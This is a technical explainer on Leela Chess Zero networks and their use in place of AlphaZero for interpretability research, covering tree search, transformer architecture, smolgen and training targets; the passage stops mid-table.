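# Leela Chess Zero networks as an open substitute for AlphaZero in interpretability research

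## AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and why researchers study the open one

Leela Chess Zero, also called Leela or Lc0, is a free chess engine that volunteers have built and trained since 2018. It reproduces the method of AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Both engines are built around a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than by programmers.

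Interpretability researchers try to find out which quantities such a network represents internally, where it represents them, and which of them affect its output. To do this, they need the network's weights. DeepMind kept AlphaZero's weights private, while the Leela project publishes its own, so researchers outside DeepMind who want to study the inside of a strong chess network mostly use one of Leela's.

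Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that chess suits this research because programmers have long designed chess engines by hand, so they know what kinds of reasoning to look for in a network. A strong chess network is also much more realistic than the small models that researchers train on artificial tasks. The study found evidence that one Leela network uses later moves in a line when choosing the current one.

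### The AlphaZero loop

The network's two main outputs for a position are a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the game's result. In AlphaZero the value is a single number. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela's value as three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss.

In normal use, both engines choose moves with a Monte Carlo tree search (tree search for short) rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The search is an ordinary program that builds a tree of positions reachable from the current one and calls the network once for each new position it adds. It uses the policy to decide which moves to favour and the value to evaluate each position it reaches. At the end, every move available in the current position (the root of the tree) has a visit count,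 the number of times the search went down that branch. In a tournament, the engine plays the most visited move.

The engine trains on games it plays against itself, running a tree search at every turn. Each position from these games is labelled with the search's visit counts, scaled to add up to one, and the final result of the game. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its policy closer to the visit counts and its value closer to the result. The adjusted network then guides the search in the next batch of games. AlphaZero started this process with random weights and the rules of chess.

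To see why the loop makes progress, suppose the policy gives a rook sacrifice 5%, but the search follows it to a forced mate and gives it 80% of its visits. The training target for the sacrifice in that position is then 0.80, and training pushes the policy towards it. The next search starts from a better guess and can look further down the line. The policy therefore learns to predict, in a single pass through the network, the result of a search that takes many. This makes the network interesting to study, because its weights must contain some method for doing, without a search tree, part of what the engine does with one.

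Self-play needs some randomness, or the games would repeat. Sandmann and colleagues describe how Leela adds it. Random noise in the policy's probabilities at the root makes the search try moves that the policy considers unlikely to be good. The program also chooses which move to play at random, in proportion to visit counts, and the choice is more random in the opening than later. A tournament search has no such noise.

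DeepMind's experiment was hard to repeat because of its scale. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network. After nine hours of training, it beat Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine, with 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the fixed minute per move and said his program had too little memory. DeepMind later reported a 1,000-game match under less restrictive conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

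### One step of the tree search

The search decides where to go next by a simple formula. It starts at the root and follows, at every position on the way, the move *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Sandmann and colleagues give this as Leela's rule, a variant of AlphaZero's. The symbols stand for the following:

- Q(a) is the average value of all positions that the search has evaluated below move *a*. Each evaluation is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so Q runs from −1 to +1.
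- P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, also called its prior.
- N(a) is the number of visits the move has had so far, and ΣN is the total for all moves in the position.
- c sets how much weight the second term gets against the first. It grows slowly as visits accumulate.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and that the search has seldom visited. Here is one step with three candidate moves, invented numbers, 100 visits so far (so that √ΣN = 10) and c = 2:

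| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight development | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.60 × 10 / 61 = 0.197 | 0.297 |
| Bishop development | 0.30 | 35 | 0.12 | 2 × 0.30 × 10 / 36 = 0.167 | 0.287 |
| Rook sacrifice | 0.10 | 5 | 0.02 | 2 × 0.10 × 10 / 6 = 0.333 | 0.353 |

The search selects the sacrifice, although it has the lowest prior and the lowest average value of the three, because it has had only five visits. It then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and repeats this down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The search includes the result in the average Q at every position along the path, flipping its sign at each move because what is good for one player is bad for the other. (A move here is one turn by one player, also called a ply or half-move.) The search scores checkmates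 and draws by rule exactly, without using the network.

Suppose the evaluation is +0.50 for the side that sacrificed. Q for the sacrifice rises to (5 × 0.02 + 0.50) / 6 = 0.10 and its score is now about 0.39, so the search visits the sacrifice again. If the evaluation is −0.40, Q falls to −0.05 and the score to about 0.24, so the next visit goes to the knight move.

The prior matters most at the start. As N(a) grows, the bonus shrinks and the averages determine the choice. But a very low prior can delay a good move for a long time. With c held at 2, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 would need about 28,000 visits to other moves before its bonus reached 0.333, the sacrifice's bonus in the table. The full engine can often correct a fault in the policy this way, though it takes more computing time. In interpretability work, "a Leela network" usually means a single pass through the network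 without tree search, so these faults go uncorrected.

### The private network and the public one

Outsiders have access only to published papers about AlphaZero and its published games, so studies of its internals have come from DeepMind and its collaborators. Jenner and colleagues cite two such studies, one led by Thomas McGrath and the other by Lisa Schut, which looked for chess concepts inside the network. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis is an author of both, and former world champion Vladimir Kramnik is an author of McGrath's. Researchers outside that group cannot rerun these experiments on the same network or run new ones on it.

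Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced the Leela project on a computer chess forum on 9 January 2018. He adapted it from Leela Zero, a similar reproduction for Go by Gian-Carlo Pascutto. Volunteers' home computers took the place of DeepMind's processors. They downloaded the latest network from a server, played games with it and sent the games back for training. By June 2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, at about a million a day.

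In the spring of 2018, Leela finished eighth in the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which many treat as the unofficial world championship for programs. Its only win came when the opposing program crashed. A year later it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final, becoming the first engine built on a neural network to win the title, and it won again in 2020. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network for judging positions, and Leela has lost every final against Stockfish since.

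Leela finished third in TCEC's top division in 2026 and missed the final. It scored 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and the newcomer Reckless with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, which also lists Leela as runner-up in the January 2026 TCEC Cup. Sandmann and colleagues cite TCEC when they call Leela the strongest neural chess engine. That description is accurate only if "neural" excludes engines like Stockfish, in which a small network supports a much larger conventional search.

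The engine's latest stable release, version 0.32.1, dates from November 2025. Version 0.32.0 reorganised the code so that several search algorithms can exist side by side, including two named policyhead and valuehead after the network's outputs (NewReleases, *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*). Development continues with few contributors. A project message from April 2026, copied in Jung's *Lc0 Status Update* (2026), credits one person with doing much of the work effectively alone.

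The engine's tournament results are of limited use for interpretability because they depend on tree search as well as the network. Jenner and colleagues point to a bot on the chess site Lichess that played from a Leela policy alone and reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games, which they judge far better than most amateurs and clearly below the best humans. Sandmann and colleagues put the network from their own study on Lichess and measured lower ratings, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, which still indicate that it has learned a good deal of chess. Their network was, if anything, slightly larger than the earlier bot's, but their bot sampled its first moves of each game from the policy for variety, which may account for part of the gap.

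### What "open" covers

The word "open" covers Leela's code, training data and weights, which differ in legal status. Jenner and colleagues report that, for the network they used, the code is under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL-3), which lets anyone use, change and pass on the program as long as modified versions that they distribute stay under the same terms. The training data are under the Open Database License, which works in a similar way for collections of data. They found no stated licence for the weights, which anyone can download from the project's site. Sandmann and colleagues list Leela as a whole under GPL-3 without separating weights from code, so their entry does not establish whether that licence covers the weights. This makes little difference to someone who only wants to download and study a network, but someone who wants to publish an altered copy has no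 written permission to do so, although converted copies do circulate.

The weights, code and data each make a different kind of experiment possible. With the weights, a researcher can read every intermediate number in the network and can also change the network. Jenner and colleagues changed theirs because it takes the seven preceding positions as input along with the current one, and an artificially altered position has no such history. They trained the network a little further until it behaved the same without the history. Sandmann and colleagues used the code to run the original self-play search on chess puzzles and see what training target it would have produced for them. With the data, anyone with enough computing power can train another network and compare the two.

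Most researchers need to convert a downloaded weights file before they can study it, because they work in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, while Leela's engine is written in C++. Jenner and colleagues released leela-interp, a code package that converts the official networks from ONNX, an exchange format, to PyTorch. The conversion is automatic apart from a few manual corrections, and the package uses another library, nnsight, to read and overwrite the network's intermediate values. Sandmann and colleagues built on the same code. The other main tool is lczerolens, Yoann Poupart's general library for analysing Leela networks in PyTorch, which reached version 0.4.0 in 2026 and has the permissive MIT licence. It can download converted networks from the model-sharing site Hugging Face with one command. The lczerolens tutorial *Automated Interpretability* shows this, but it ends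 with a to-do note after loading two networks. yp-edu's blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) aims to reproduce the findings of Jenner and colleagues with the library.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. The newer Leela networks are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and they keep a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares at every layer. Researchers can therefore look for information stored at a particular square and layer. Most of the work on Leela does this with one of three methods.

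A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity off a network's activations. For example, a researcher could record the activations in ten thousand positions, train a probe to tell from them whether the king of the side to move is in check, and test it on new positions. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have computed the answer from the raw position, so Jenner and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

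Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, then repeats the first run with one activation, or one square's activations at one layer, replaced by the values from the altered run. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that differs between the two positions and affects the output. Suppose a white rook can take an undefended knight on d5, and the altered position adds a black pawn on e6 that defends it. If copying only the d5 activations from the altered run makes the network rate the capture poorly, then the network stores at d5 something about whether the knight is defended. The method can't detect information that is the same in both positions, so the choice of alteration limits what it can find.

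In ablation, a cruder method, researchers set an internal quantity to zero and measure how the output changes. In a transformer, a natural choice is an attention weight, which controls how much one square's activations draw on another's. In the position with the black pawn, one could zero the weight that carries information from e6 to d5 and see whether the network favors the rook capture again. The quantity may never be zero in ordinary play, so a large effect can also come from general damage to the network. Careful researchers therefore also ablate parts they believe are irrelevant, for comparison.

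Researchers measure such effects in log odds. For a move with probability p, the log odds are log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. They use log odds because equal changes in probability can mean very different things. A fall from 99% to 98% roughly halves the odds of the move, as does a fall from 50% to 33%, and each lowers the log odds by about 0.7. Jenner and colleagues use a reduction of 1.5 as a threshold, which is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%.

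All three methods give results about the particular network they are run on. Leela shares AlphaZero's loop and search rule and, in outline, its training target. AlphaZero's network was convolutional, an older design that combines information from neighbouring squares step by step, and the early Leela networks resembled it. But the network that Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues analysed is a transformer, trained on stored searches of an earlier network instead of its own games. If it looks ahead because its policy has to predict the outcome of a search, AlphaZero's network probably does too. If it looks ahead because attention lets any square draw on any other in a single step, we can't infer that AlphaZero's does. A claim that Leela can substitute for AlphaZero therefore needs to specify in what respect.

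## How Leela networks are built, from convolutional to transformer generations

The Leela project has released many networks since 2018, from convolutional ones to today's transformers. They also differ in size and training, so readers of a result about "Leela" need to know which network the researchers studied.

### Generations and names

The change of design began in 2022, when a contributor known as Arcturai built a policy output that uses attention, according to Leela Chess Zero's *2022 progress* (2023), a review on the project's site. This led to replacing the whole convolutional network with a transformer. By January 2023 the developers considered one of these transformers, BT2, the strongest network in existence. According to the developers' summary, which Srdja quotes in *Lc0 Blog Post* on the TalkChess forum, BT2 improved on BT1 with more attention heads and a module called smolgen,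 BT3 added more heads and a new input layer, and BT4 doubled the model's size.

A network's file name gives its main dimensions. In T82-768x15x24h, T82 is the project's label for the run that produced the network. The network represents each square with 768 numbers (its width) and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Longer names add details of training. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started from BT4-1024x15x32h-swa-6147500. Here "swa" stands for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training, and the last number appears to count training steps.

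| Network | Date | Type | Weights | Elo of the policy alone | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Convolutional | – | 1620 ± 22 | 61.0% |
| First Leela networks | from 2018 | Convolutional | – | – | – |
| Leela-CNN | before the transformers | Convolutional, 512 filters, depth 40 | 195 million | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% |
| BT2 | by January 2023 | Transformer | – | – | – |
| T82 | by 2024 | Transformer, 768x15x24h | 95 or 109 million | 2268 ± 25 | 88.6% |
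| BT3 | by February 2024 | Transformer | about half of BT4's | – | – |
| BT4 | by February 2024 | Transformer, 1024x15x32h | 191 million | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% |

The last two columns measure the policy's top move, without tree search. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Every network was tested on the same 10,000 puzzle positions from Lichess. A dash marks a missing figure.

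*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measured Leela-CNN and BT4, and Sandmann and colleagues measured T82. DeepMind's figures for AlphaZero are reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024). All the ratings are tied to one DeepMind tournament, but the opponents differed, and T82 played mostly against weakened versions of itself. A gap of 50 points between two rows may therefore not reflect a difference in strength. The gap of about 650 points between AlphaZero and T82 is too large to be explained by the choice of opponents, and the puzzle scores put the networks in the same order. T82 plays much better in a single pass than AlphaZero's network does, so it may contain methods that AlphaZero's network never learned.

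The figures in the BT4 row are for a network that Monroe and colleagues call Leela-CF. Their announcement, copied to a German forum by Jung (2026) in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*, presents the paper as one about BT4's architecture. Miłosz and colleagues treat the released BT4 file as the same network, and its step count fits the 6 million steps for which Leela-CF trained. The dates fit less well, because Leela-CF trained on games from a run of April 2024 and the project's blog had already reported tests of a BT4 network in February. "BT4" probably covers more than one set of weights, so a study of it should give the full file name. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues still ranked the released BT4 file as the strongest network for play without search.

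"Chessformer" is ambiguous too. Monroe and Chalmers first used the name in 2024 for a design without smolgen. Their largest network, CF-240M, has a width of 1,024, 15 layers and 32 heads, like BT4, so both would be 1024x15x32h under the naming scheme. But CF-240M has 243 million weights, much wider feed-forward layers and a different way of encoding where squares lie.

### From convolution to attention

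In a convolutional network like AlphaZero's, each layer computes new numbers for a square from the old numbers of that square and its immediate neighbours. The network is also residual, meaning it adds the results to the old numbers instead of replacing them. If a rook on a1 attacks a8, information about the rook needs seven layers to reach a8, but a transformer can move it there in one layer.

Monroe and Chalmers point out that DeepMind's team had already noted this weakness. AlphaZero inherited its design from a Go program, and long-range interactions matter much more in chess than in Go.

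Monroe and colleagues argue that their transformer design makes interpretability work easier because researchers can attribute activations to individual squares. This advantage is only partly new, since a convolutional network also keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. The transformer adds attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In a convolutional network, information passing from a1 to a8 goes through the squares between and mixes with their contents on the way.

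### What goes into T82

T82 receives a position as 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid of numbers:

- For the current position, 12 planes mark where each type of piece of each colour stands, and one more marks whether the position is a repetition.
- The seven preceding positions take 13 planes each in the same format, which makes 91.
- Four planes give castling rights, one the side to move, and one the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.
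- Two constant planes, all zeros and all ones, survive from the convolutional networks, which used them to detect the board's edge.

The program orients the board so that the player to move is always on the same side, and it labels pieces as "own" and "opponent's" instead of white and black. This way, the network doesn't have to learn everything separately for each color.

Next, the program cuts the stack of planes into 64 columns, one per square, with 112 numbers in each. It appends another 64 numbers to each column. For square *i*, the *j*-th is 1 if some kind of piece could move from *i* to *j* on an empty board, 0 if none could, and −1 if *i* = *j*. Square a1 has 23 ones (21 for queen moves and two for knight moves), and d4 has 35. A learned map then turns each column's 176 numbers into 768. Researchers call the result a square token, by analogy with the tokens, or word-pieces, that a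 language model processes.

At this point, no information has passed between squares. The token for d5 contains the piece on d5, what stood there in the last seven positions, the square's fixed geometry and a few facts about the whole game, such as castling rights. If a researcher later finds information in the d5 token about a bishop on b3 attacking d5, the network's layers must have added it.

This makes the square token the most useful feature of the design for an interpretability researcher, but a token isn't guaranteed to represent only its own square. For example, the network could use a quiet corner square's token to store unrelated information. Jenner and colleagues report that activations do correspond to their squares in meaningful ways, and that T82 typically stores information about a move in the tokens of the squares involved. They studied a variant of T82 that ignores past positions.

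### One layer of T82

Each of the 15 layers has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square on its own.

A head computes three short lists of 32 numbers from each square token: a query, a key and a value. (This value has nothing to do with the network's value output.) To decide how much square *i* should draw on square *j*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is high when what *i* is looking for matches what *j* has on offer. The full score is:

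score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √32 + b(i, j)

The term b(i, j) comes from smolgen. For each square *i*, softmax turns the 64 scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to give *i* a weighted average of all the squares' value lists. The 24 heads do this in parallel with different learned maps, and their outputs of 32 numbers each join into a list of 768, the length of a token. A final map mixes these outputs, and the layer adds the result to the token.

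Any two squares can attend to each other, whereas in most language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. One pass through T82 produces 15 × 24 × 64 × 64 attention weights, about 1.5 million.

The feed-forward part expands each token from 768 numbers to 1,024, sets negative values to zero, squares the rest and maps the result back to 768 numbers. Transformers for language and images usually expand by a factor of four, which here would mean 3,072. Leela Chess Zero's developers found that chess networks gain very little from the larger expansion (*Transformer Progress*, 2024). They also found that small heads work best, down to a length of 8, although BT3 and BT4 kept 32. As a result, T82 devotes an unusually large share of the network to attention, with 360 heads in all. This suits researchers because they can draw a head's weights on a chessboard.

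### Smolgen

Attention does not itself represent where tokens are, so every transformer needs some way to encode their arrangement. Nearby words usually matter most in text, but distance is a poor guide on a chessboard, where a bishop on a1 may be more relevant to h8 than to a2. Which squares matter to each other also depends on which pieces remain and where they stand. Long diagonals matter little when locked pawns block them, and knight moves are irrelevant once the knights are gone.

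Smolgen handles this by computing a fresh set of biases for every position. Monroe and colleagues renamed it Geometric Attention Bias and give the steps:

1. A learned map shortens each square's token, to 32 numbers in some of their networks. The module then joins the 64 short lists into one and compresses it to a summary of the whole board.
2. For each head, a further map turns this summary into a set of mixing coefficients.
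3. A final map, which all layers share, holds a stock of templates. Each template is a 64×64 table with one number for every pair of squares. The head's bias table is a sum of the templates, weighted by its coefficients.
4. The head adds its bias table to the query–key scores before the softmax.

Leela-CF replaces the first step with an average over squares, which saves weights. With the coefficients written as *w* and the templates as *T*, the bias for head *h* is

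b(i, j) = w₁ · T₁(i, j) + w₂ · T₂(i, j) + …

where only the coefficients change with the position. In T82 the module produces 24 × 64 × 64 biases in each layer, or 98,304.

The templates reduce the number of weights the module needs. Leela-CF uses a board summary of 256 numbers and 256 templates. Mapping the summary directly to the biases of all 32 heads would take about 34 million weights per layer, or 500 million over 15 layers, more than twice as many as the entire network has. With templates, mapping the summary to coefficients takes about 2 million weights per layer, and the templates themselves, which all layers share, add about 1 million in total.

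That shared map may also explain why published sizes for T82 differ. Jenner and colleagues give 109 million weights, and Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million. If T82's smolgen has the same inner dimensions as Leela-CF's, counting the shared map once in every layer instead of once overall adds 14 copies of 1.05 million weights, or 14.7 million. This nearly matches the difference, so the two figures very probably describe the same network.

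Here is how the two parts of the score combine. Monroe and colleagues show a position with a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. Suppose that the head for c1 considers only three squares. The scores are invented:

| Square | Query–key score | Smolgen bias | Sum | Weight without smolgen | Weight with smolgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c5, the pinned knight | 2 | 2 | 4 | 47% | 84% |
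| f6, a black queen | 2 | −1 | 1 | 47% | 4% |
| c3, empty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6% | 11% |

The query–key part picks out important pieces wherever they stand, smolgen picks out squares that a rook on c1 could reach, and only the knight scores well on both.

Monroe and colleagues tested whether this division holds generally by running 30,000 positions from online blitz games through Maia-3, a network of the same design that they trained to predict human moves. The scores for one square had an average correlation from position to position of 0.77 for smolgen and 0.23 for the query–key part. Between different squares in the same position, the average correlation was 0.005 for smolgen and 0.82 for the query–key part. Smolgen thus mostly supplies geometry specific to each square, and the query–key part mostly picks out what matters on the board as a whole.

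The geometry can change during a game, though. In one head of Leela-CF's late layers, the smolgen biases cover many kinds of piece movement early in the game and shift to king moves in the endgame. By contrast, Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads in CF-240M, which has no smolgen, follow the moves of one piece type even after the last piece of that type has left the board. A "knight head" may therefore behave differently in different Leela-style transformers, depending on how each network encodes positions.

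Smolgen is the most awkward part of the network for interpretability. To explain why c1 attends to c5, a researcher has to consider a compressed summary of all 64 squares as well as the tokens of those two squares, and no one has yet worked out what such a summary contains. Jenner and colleagues expect smolgen to make it much harder to explain how attention patterns arise, so they took the patterns as given and studied what the heads do with them. Smolgen also complicates patching, since changing one square's activations alters the summary and can therefore shift attention between other squares.

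### How much smolgen helps

The developers' 2024 blog post estimates that smolgen makes a network play as if it were 50% larger and reduces the number of positions it evaluates per second by only 10%. The evidence in *Chessformer* comes from much smaller networks. Monroe and colleagues trained four of them on the same games for 1.4 million steps each, using different ways to encode where squares are. "Absolute" adds a fixed learned list of numbers to each square's token. "Relative" adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on how many files and ranks separate the two squares.

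| Encoding | Weights | Policy accuracy | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 million | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Relative | 3.67 million | 57.5% | 63.2% | 40 |
| Smolgen, narrower network | 2.51 million | 57.0% | 61.5% | −4 |
| Smolgen | 4.01 million | 58.5% | 64.2% | 83 |

The Elo figures are relative to the absolute encoding and have an uncertainty of 18 points either way. The full smolgen network is stronger than both alternatives, with about 9% more weights and computation. The narrower smolgen network matches the absolute encoding with roughly 60% of the computation, so the extra weights probably don't explain the gain. Smolgen also did better when the team trained networks to predict human moves. A network of 5 million weights predicted 55.4% of moves correctly with smolgen, against 54.7% and 54.6% with the other two encodings.

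These networks are more than twenty times smaller than T82, so the size of the effect in T82 is uncertain. Smolgen also may not be the only good solution. In an earlier experiment, Monroe and Chalmers tested a third method that gives every pair of squares its own learned adjustments to the queries, keys and values. It beat the absolute encoding by 1.8 percentage points of policy accuracy, about the same as smolgen's 1.9 in the later test. The two results support the general claim that chess transformers need a flexible encoding of the board, but they don't show that smolgen is the best one.

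### Normalisation

Deep networks need a way to keep values from growing or shrinking between layers. Transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's values, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Where this happens in the network matters for interpretability.

In most modern transformers, each part of a layer normalises a copy of the token, works on the copy, and adds its result to the untouched original. This arrangement goes by the name Pre-LN. The final token is then the plain sum of the input and everything the layers added. T82 uses the older arrangement, Post-LN, and normalises the token itself after each addition:

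h′ = LN(α · h + attention(h))

h″ = LN(α · h′ + feedforward(h′))

Here h is the token as it enters the layer and LN is the normalisation. The factor α comes from DeepNorm, a method that keeps training stable by giving the old token more weight than the new result. Sandmann and colleagues give α as (2 × 15)^¼, about 2.34, for 15 layers.

Suppose the attention part of the fifth layer adds 1 to one of the 768 numbers in a square's token. In a Pre-LN network that 1 stays in the final total, but T82 then applies 22 normalisations, each of which rescales it by a factor that depends on the token's other numbers at that point.

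This breaks the logit lens, a standard tool that applies a network's output stage to the tokens of an earlier layer to show which answer the network would give at that point. In a Pre-LN network, one can simply leave out the later layers. In T82, the tokens of layer 5 have not gone through the rescaling that the output stage relies on, so Sandmann and colleagues had to adapt the method. Jenner and colleagues found that the normalisation did not interfere with their patching, ablation and probing.

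The developers chose Post-LN because networks using it played better in their comparisons. Sandmann and colleagues point out that no Pre-LN Leela network exists, so nobody can test on Leela whether a finding depends on this choice.

### From square tokens to moves

After the last layer, two small networks process each of the 64 tokens. One produces a "source" list of 768 numbers for the square, describing it as a place to move from, and the other a "target" list, describing it as a place to move to. They share their first layer. The raw score of a move, called its logit, is the product of the two lists:

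logit(g1 to f3) = source(g1) · target(f3)

Doing this for all pairs of squares gives 4,096 logits. Promotions need extra logits, because a pawn that reaches the last rank can become one of several pieces. The program then discards illegal moves and applies a softmax to get the policy.

With the source–target design, the logit of a knight move from g1 to f3 depends directly on only the g1 and f3 tokens, whereas one large output layer could have read the whole board. The network must therefore bring any other relevant information, such as a threat on the other side of the board, to one of those tokens by the end of the last layer. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network may also keep its evidence about later moves in a line on the squares of those moves.

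The value output instead reduces each of the 64 tokens to 32 numbers, joins them into a list of 2,048, compresses that list to 128 and produces the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A change in the evaluation can therefore come from any square, and the output stage alone does not show which one. A third output, the moves-left head, estimates how long the game will last, and the search can use this estimate to prefer quicker wins.

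BT4 has the same basic design, with a width of 1,024 and 32 heads per layer. It also has several policy outputs on top of one shared body, so two studies of the same BT4 file could report different top moves for a position if they used different outputs.

### Strength with and without search

In February 2024, DeepMind researchers led by Anian Ruoss published a transformer that plays chess without tree search. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play, and it evaluates the position after each legal move to choose the best one. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), a blog post by the contributor lepned, compared it with Lc0's networks within the month. BT4's policy, which needs only one pass per position, scored higher on puzzles than the best DeepMind network did using its evaluations.

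The test used one of BT4's several policy outputs, which the developers call "optimistic". When Monroe and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later, the lead on puzzles was gone: Leela-CF's policy solved 93.5% and DeepMind's largest network 94.2%, with overlapping margins of error. In games, Leela-CF was rated 2374 and DeepMind's network 2299, with margins of error (37 and 36 points) that just avoid overlapping. Leela-CF's policy also needs about 56 times less computation per move. When Leela-CF evaluated every legal move and chose by value, it solved 97.2% of the puzzles and its rating rose to 2466.

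Miłosz and colleagues advise against calling such networks grandmaster-level, as some people have done. The same DeepMind network was rated 2895 against humans in online blitz but 2299 in a tournament among programs. Nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time controls required for human titles.

Monroe and colleagues also tested the new design in the full engine. They played Leela with Leela-CF against Leela with Leela-CNN, a convolutional network of almost the same size, in 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela-CF was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 Elo. At the shortest limit it won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. Both sides had equal time, so the results account for any difference in the networks' speed. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo between versions 16 and 17, which took 14 months. With Chessformer networks, Leela also won a knockout cup and two Swiss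 tournaments at TCEC, all outside the main championship, against fields that included Stockfish.

The whole 100 Elo can't be credited to smolgen, because the match compared a convolutional network with a complete transformer, and the two may also have trained on different games. Training can matter even when the architecture stays the same. In lepned's test, the older networks T2 and T80 had identical architectures, but T80 had gone through reinforcement learning and solved considerably more of the hardest puzzles.

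## What the networks were trained on: self-play, stored search games and distillation

Researchers often say that Leela networks were trained like AlphaZero. This can mean that a network improved by playing against itself, or only that it learned from the same kind of data. T82 and BT4, the two networks that matter most for interpretability, learned from games played by other networks.

### Four kinds of training

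A chess network can learn from any of these:

- Its own self-play. This is the AlphaZero loop.
- Stored search games. A new network trains on games that an earlier network played with tree search. The new network plays no training games.
- Another network's outputs. A new network learns to reproduce the policy and value that a finished network gives in a single pass, with no search in between.
- Human games. The network learns to predict the moves people played.

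The word "distillation" is used for more than one of these training methods. In machine learning, it usually means training on another network's outputs. Miłosz and colleagues use it for BT4, whose training targets were search results. Monroe and colleagues describe AlphaZero's training loop as distillation because it trains a network on the results of a search that the same network guided. If a network is called "distilled from Leela", the reader has to find out whether its training targets came from a search or from a single forward pass.

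### The policy loss and the value loss

Training on own self-play and training on stored search games use the same two losses. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from its target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Sandmann and colleagues describe the policy loss for T82 as a cross-entropy against the visit counts at the root:

policy loss = −Σ π(a) · log p(a), where π(a) = N(a) / ΣN

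Here p(a) is the policy's probability for move *a*, and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to it.

Take the three candidate moves from the earlier tree search example. Suppose the search runs for 800 visits and finds that the sacrifice wins. The numbers are invented:

| Move | Policy before | Visits | Target | Target minus policy | Policy after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
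| Knight development | 0.600 | 120 | 0.15 | −0.45 | 0.468 |
| Bishop development | 0.300 | 40 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.286 |
| Rook sacrifice | 0.100 | 640 | 0.80 | +0.70 | 0.246 |

The loss before the step is −(0.15 · log 0.60 + 0.05 · log 0.30 + 0.80 · log 0.10) = 1.98. It falls fastest when each move's logit changes in proportion to the target probability minus the policy probability. The last column shows the policy after adding that difference to each logit. This step reduces the loss to 1.30 and more than doubles the probability of the sacrifice.

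Real training changes weights that the network uses in every position, rather than adjusting the logits of one position directly. Each change is much smaller, but it also affects the policy in similar positions, so the network can learn a pattern of sacrifice in one position and apply it in others.

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the policy equals the target. Putting 98% on the sacrifice and 1% on each of the other moves would give a loss of 0.94, because the search also spent visits on those moves. The policy's 80% is therefore a prediction of the share of search visits the sacrifice receives, not the probability that it is the best move.

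For the value output, the target is the result of the game:

value loss = −log v(result)

where v(result) is the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Suppose the network predicts a win with 30%, a draw with 50% and a loss with 20%. If the player to move goes on to win, the loss is −log 0.30 = 1.20. For AlphaZero's single-number value, DeepMind used the squared difference from the result instead.

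The game result is a noisier target than the visit counts because it also depends on every later move, and some of those moves are random in self-play. The same position can lead to a win in one game and a draw in another. Monroe and colleagues point out that no network could predict such data perfectly. Their small test networks predicted about 89% of results correctly.

Here is how the policy target for the same position might look under each kind of training, again with invented numbers:

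| Training material | Knight | Bishop | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own self-play | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Stored search games | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Another network's outputs | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| One human game | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows differ only because different networks guided the search. The third row contains only the other network's output from a single pass. In the human game, the player missed the sacrifice, so training on that game would lower the sacrifice's probability.

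### Where each network belongs

| Network | Who played the training games | Policy target |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The network in training, with search | Visit counts |
| First Leela networks | The network in training, with search | Visit counts |
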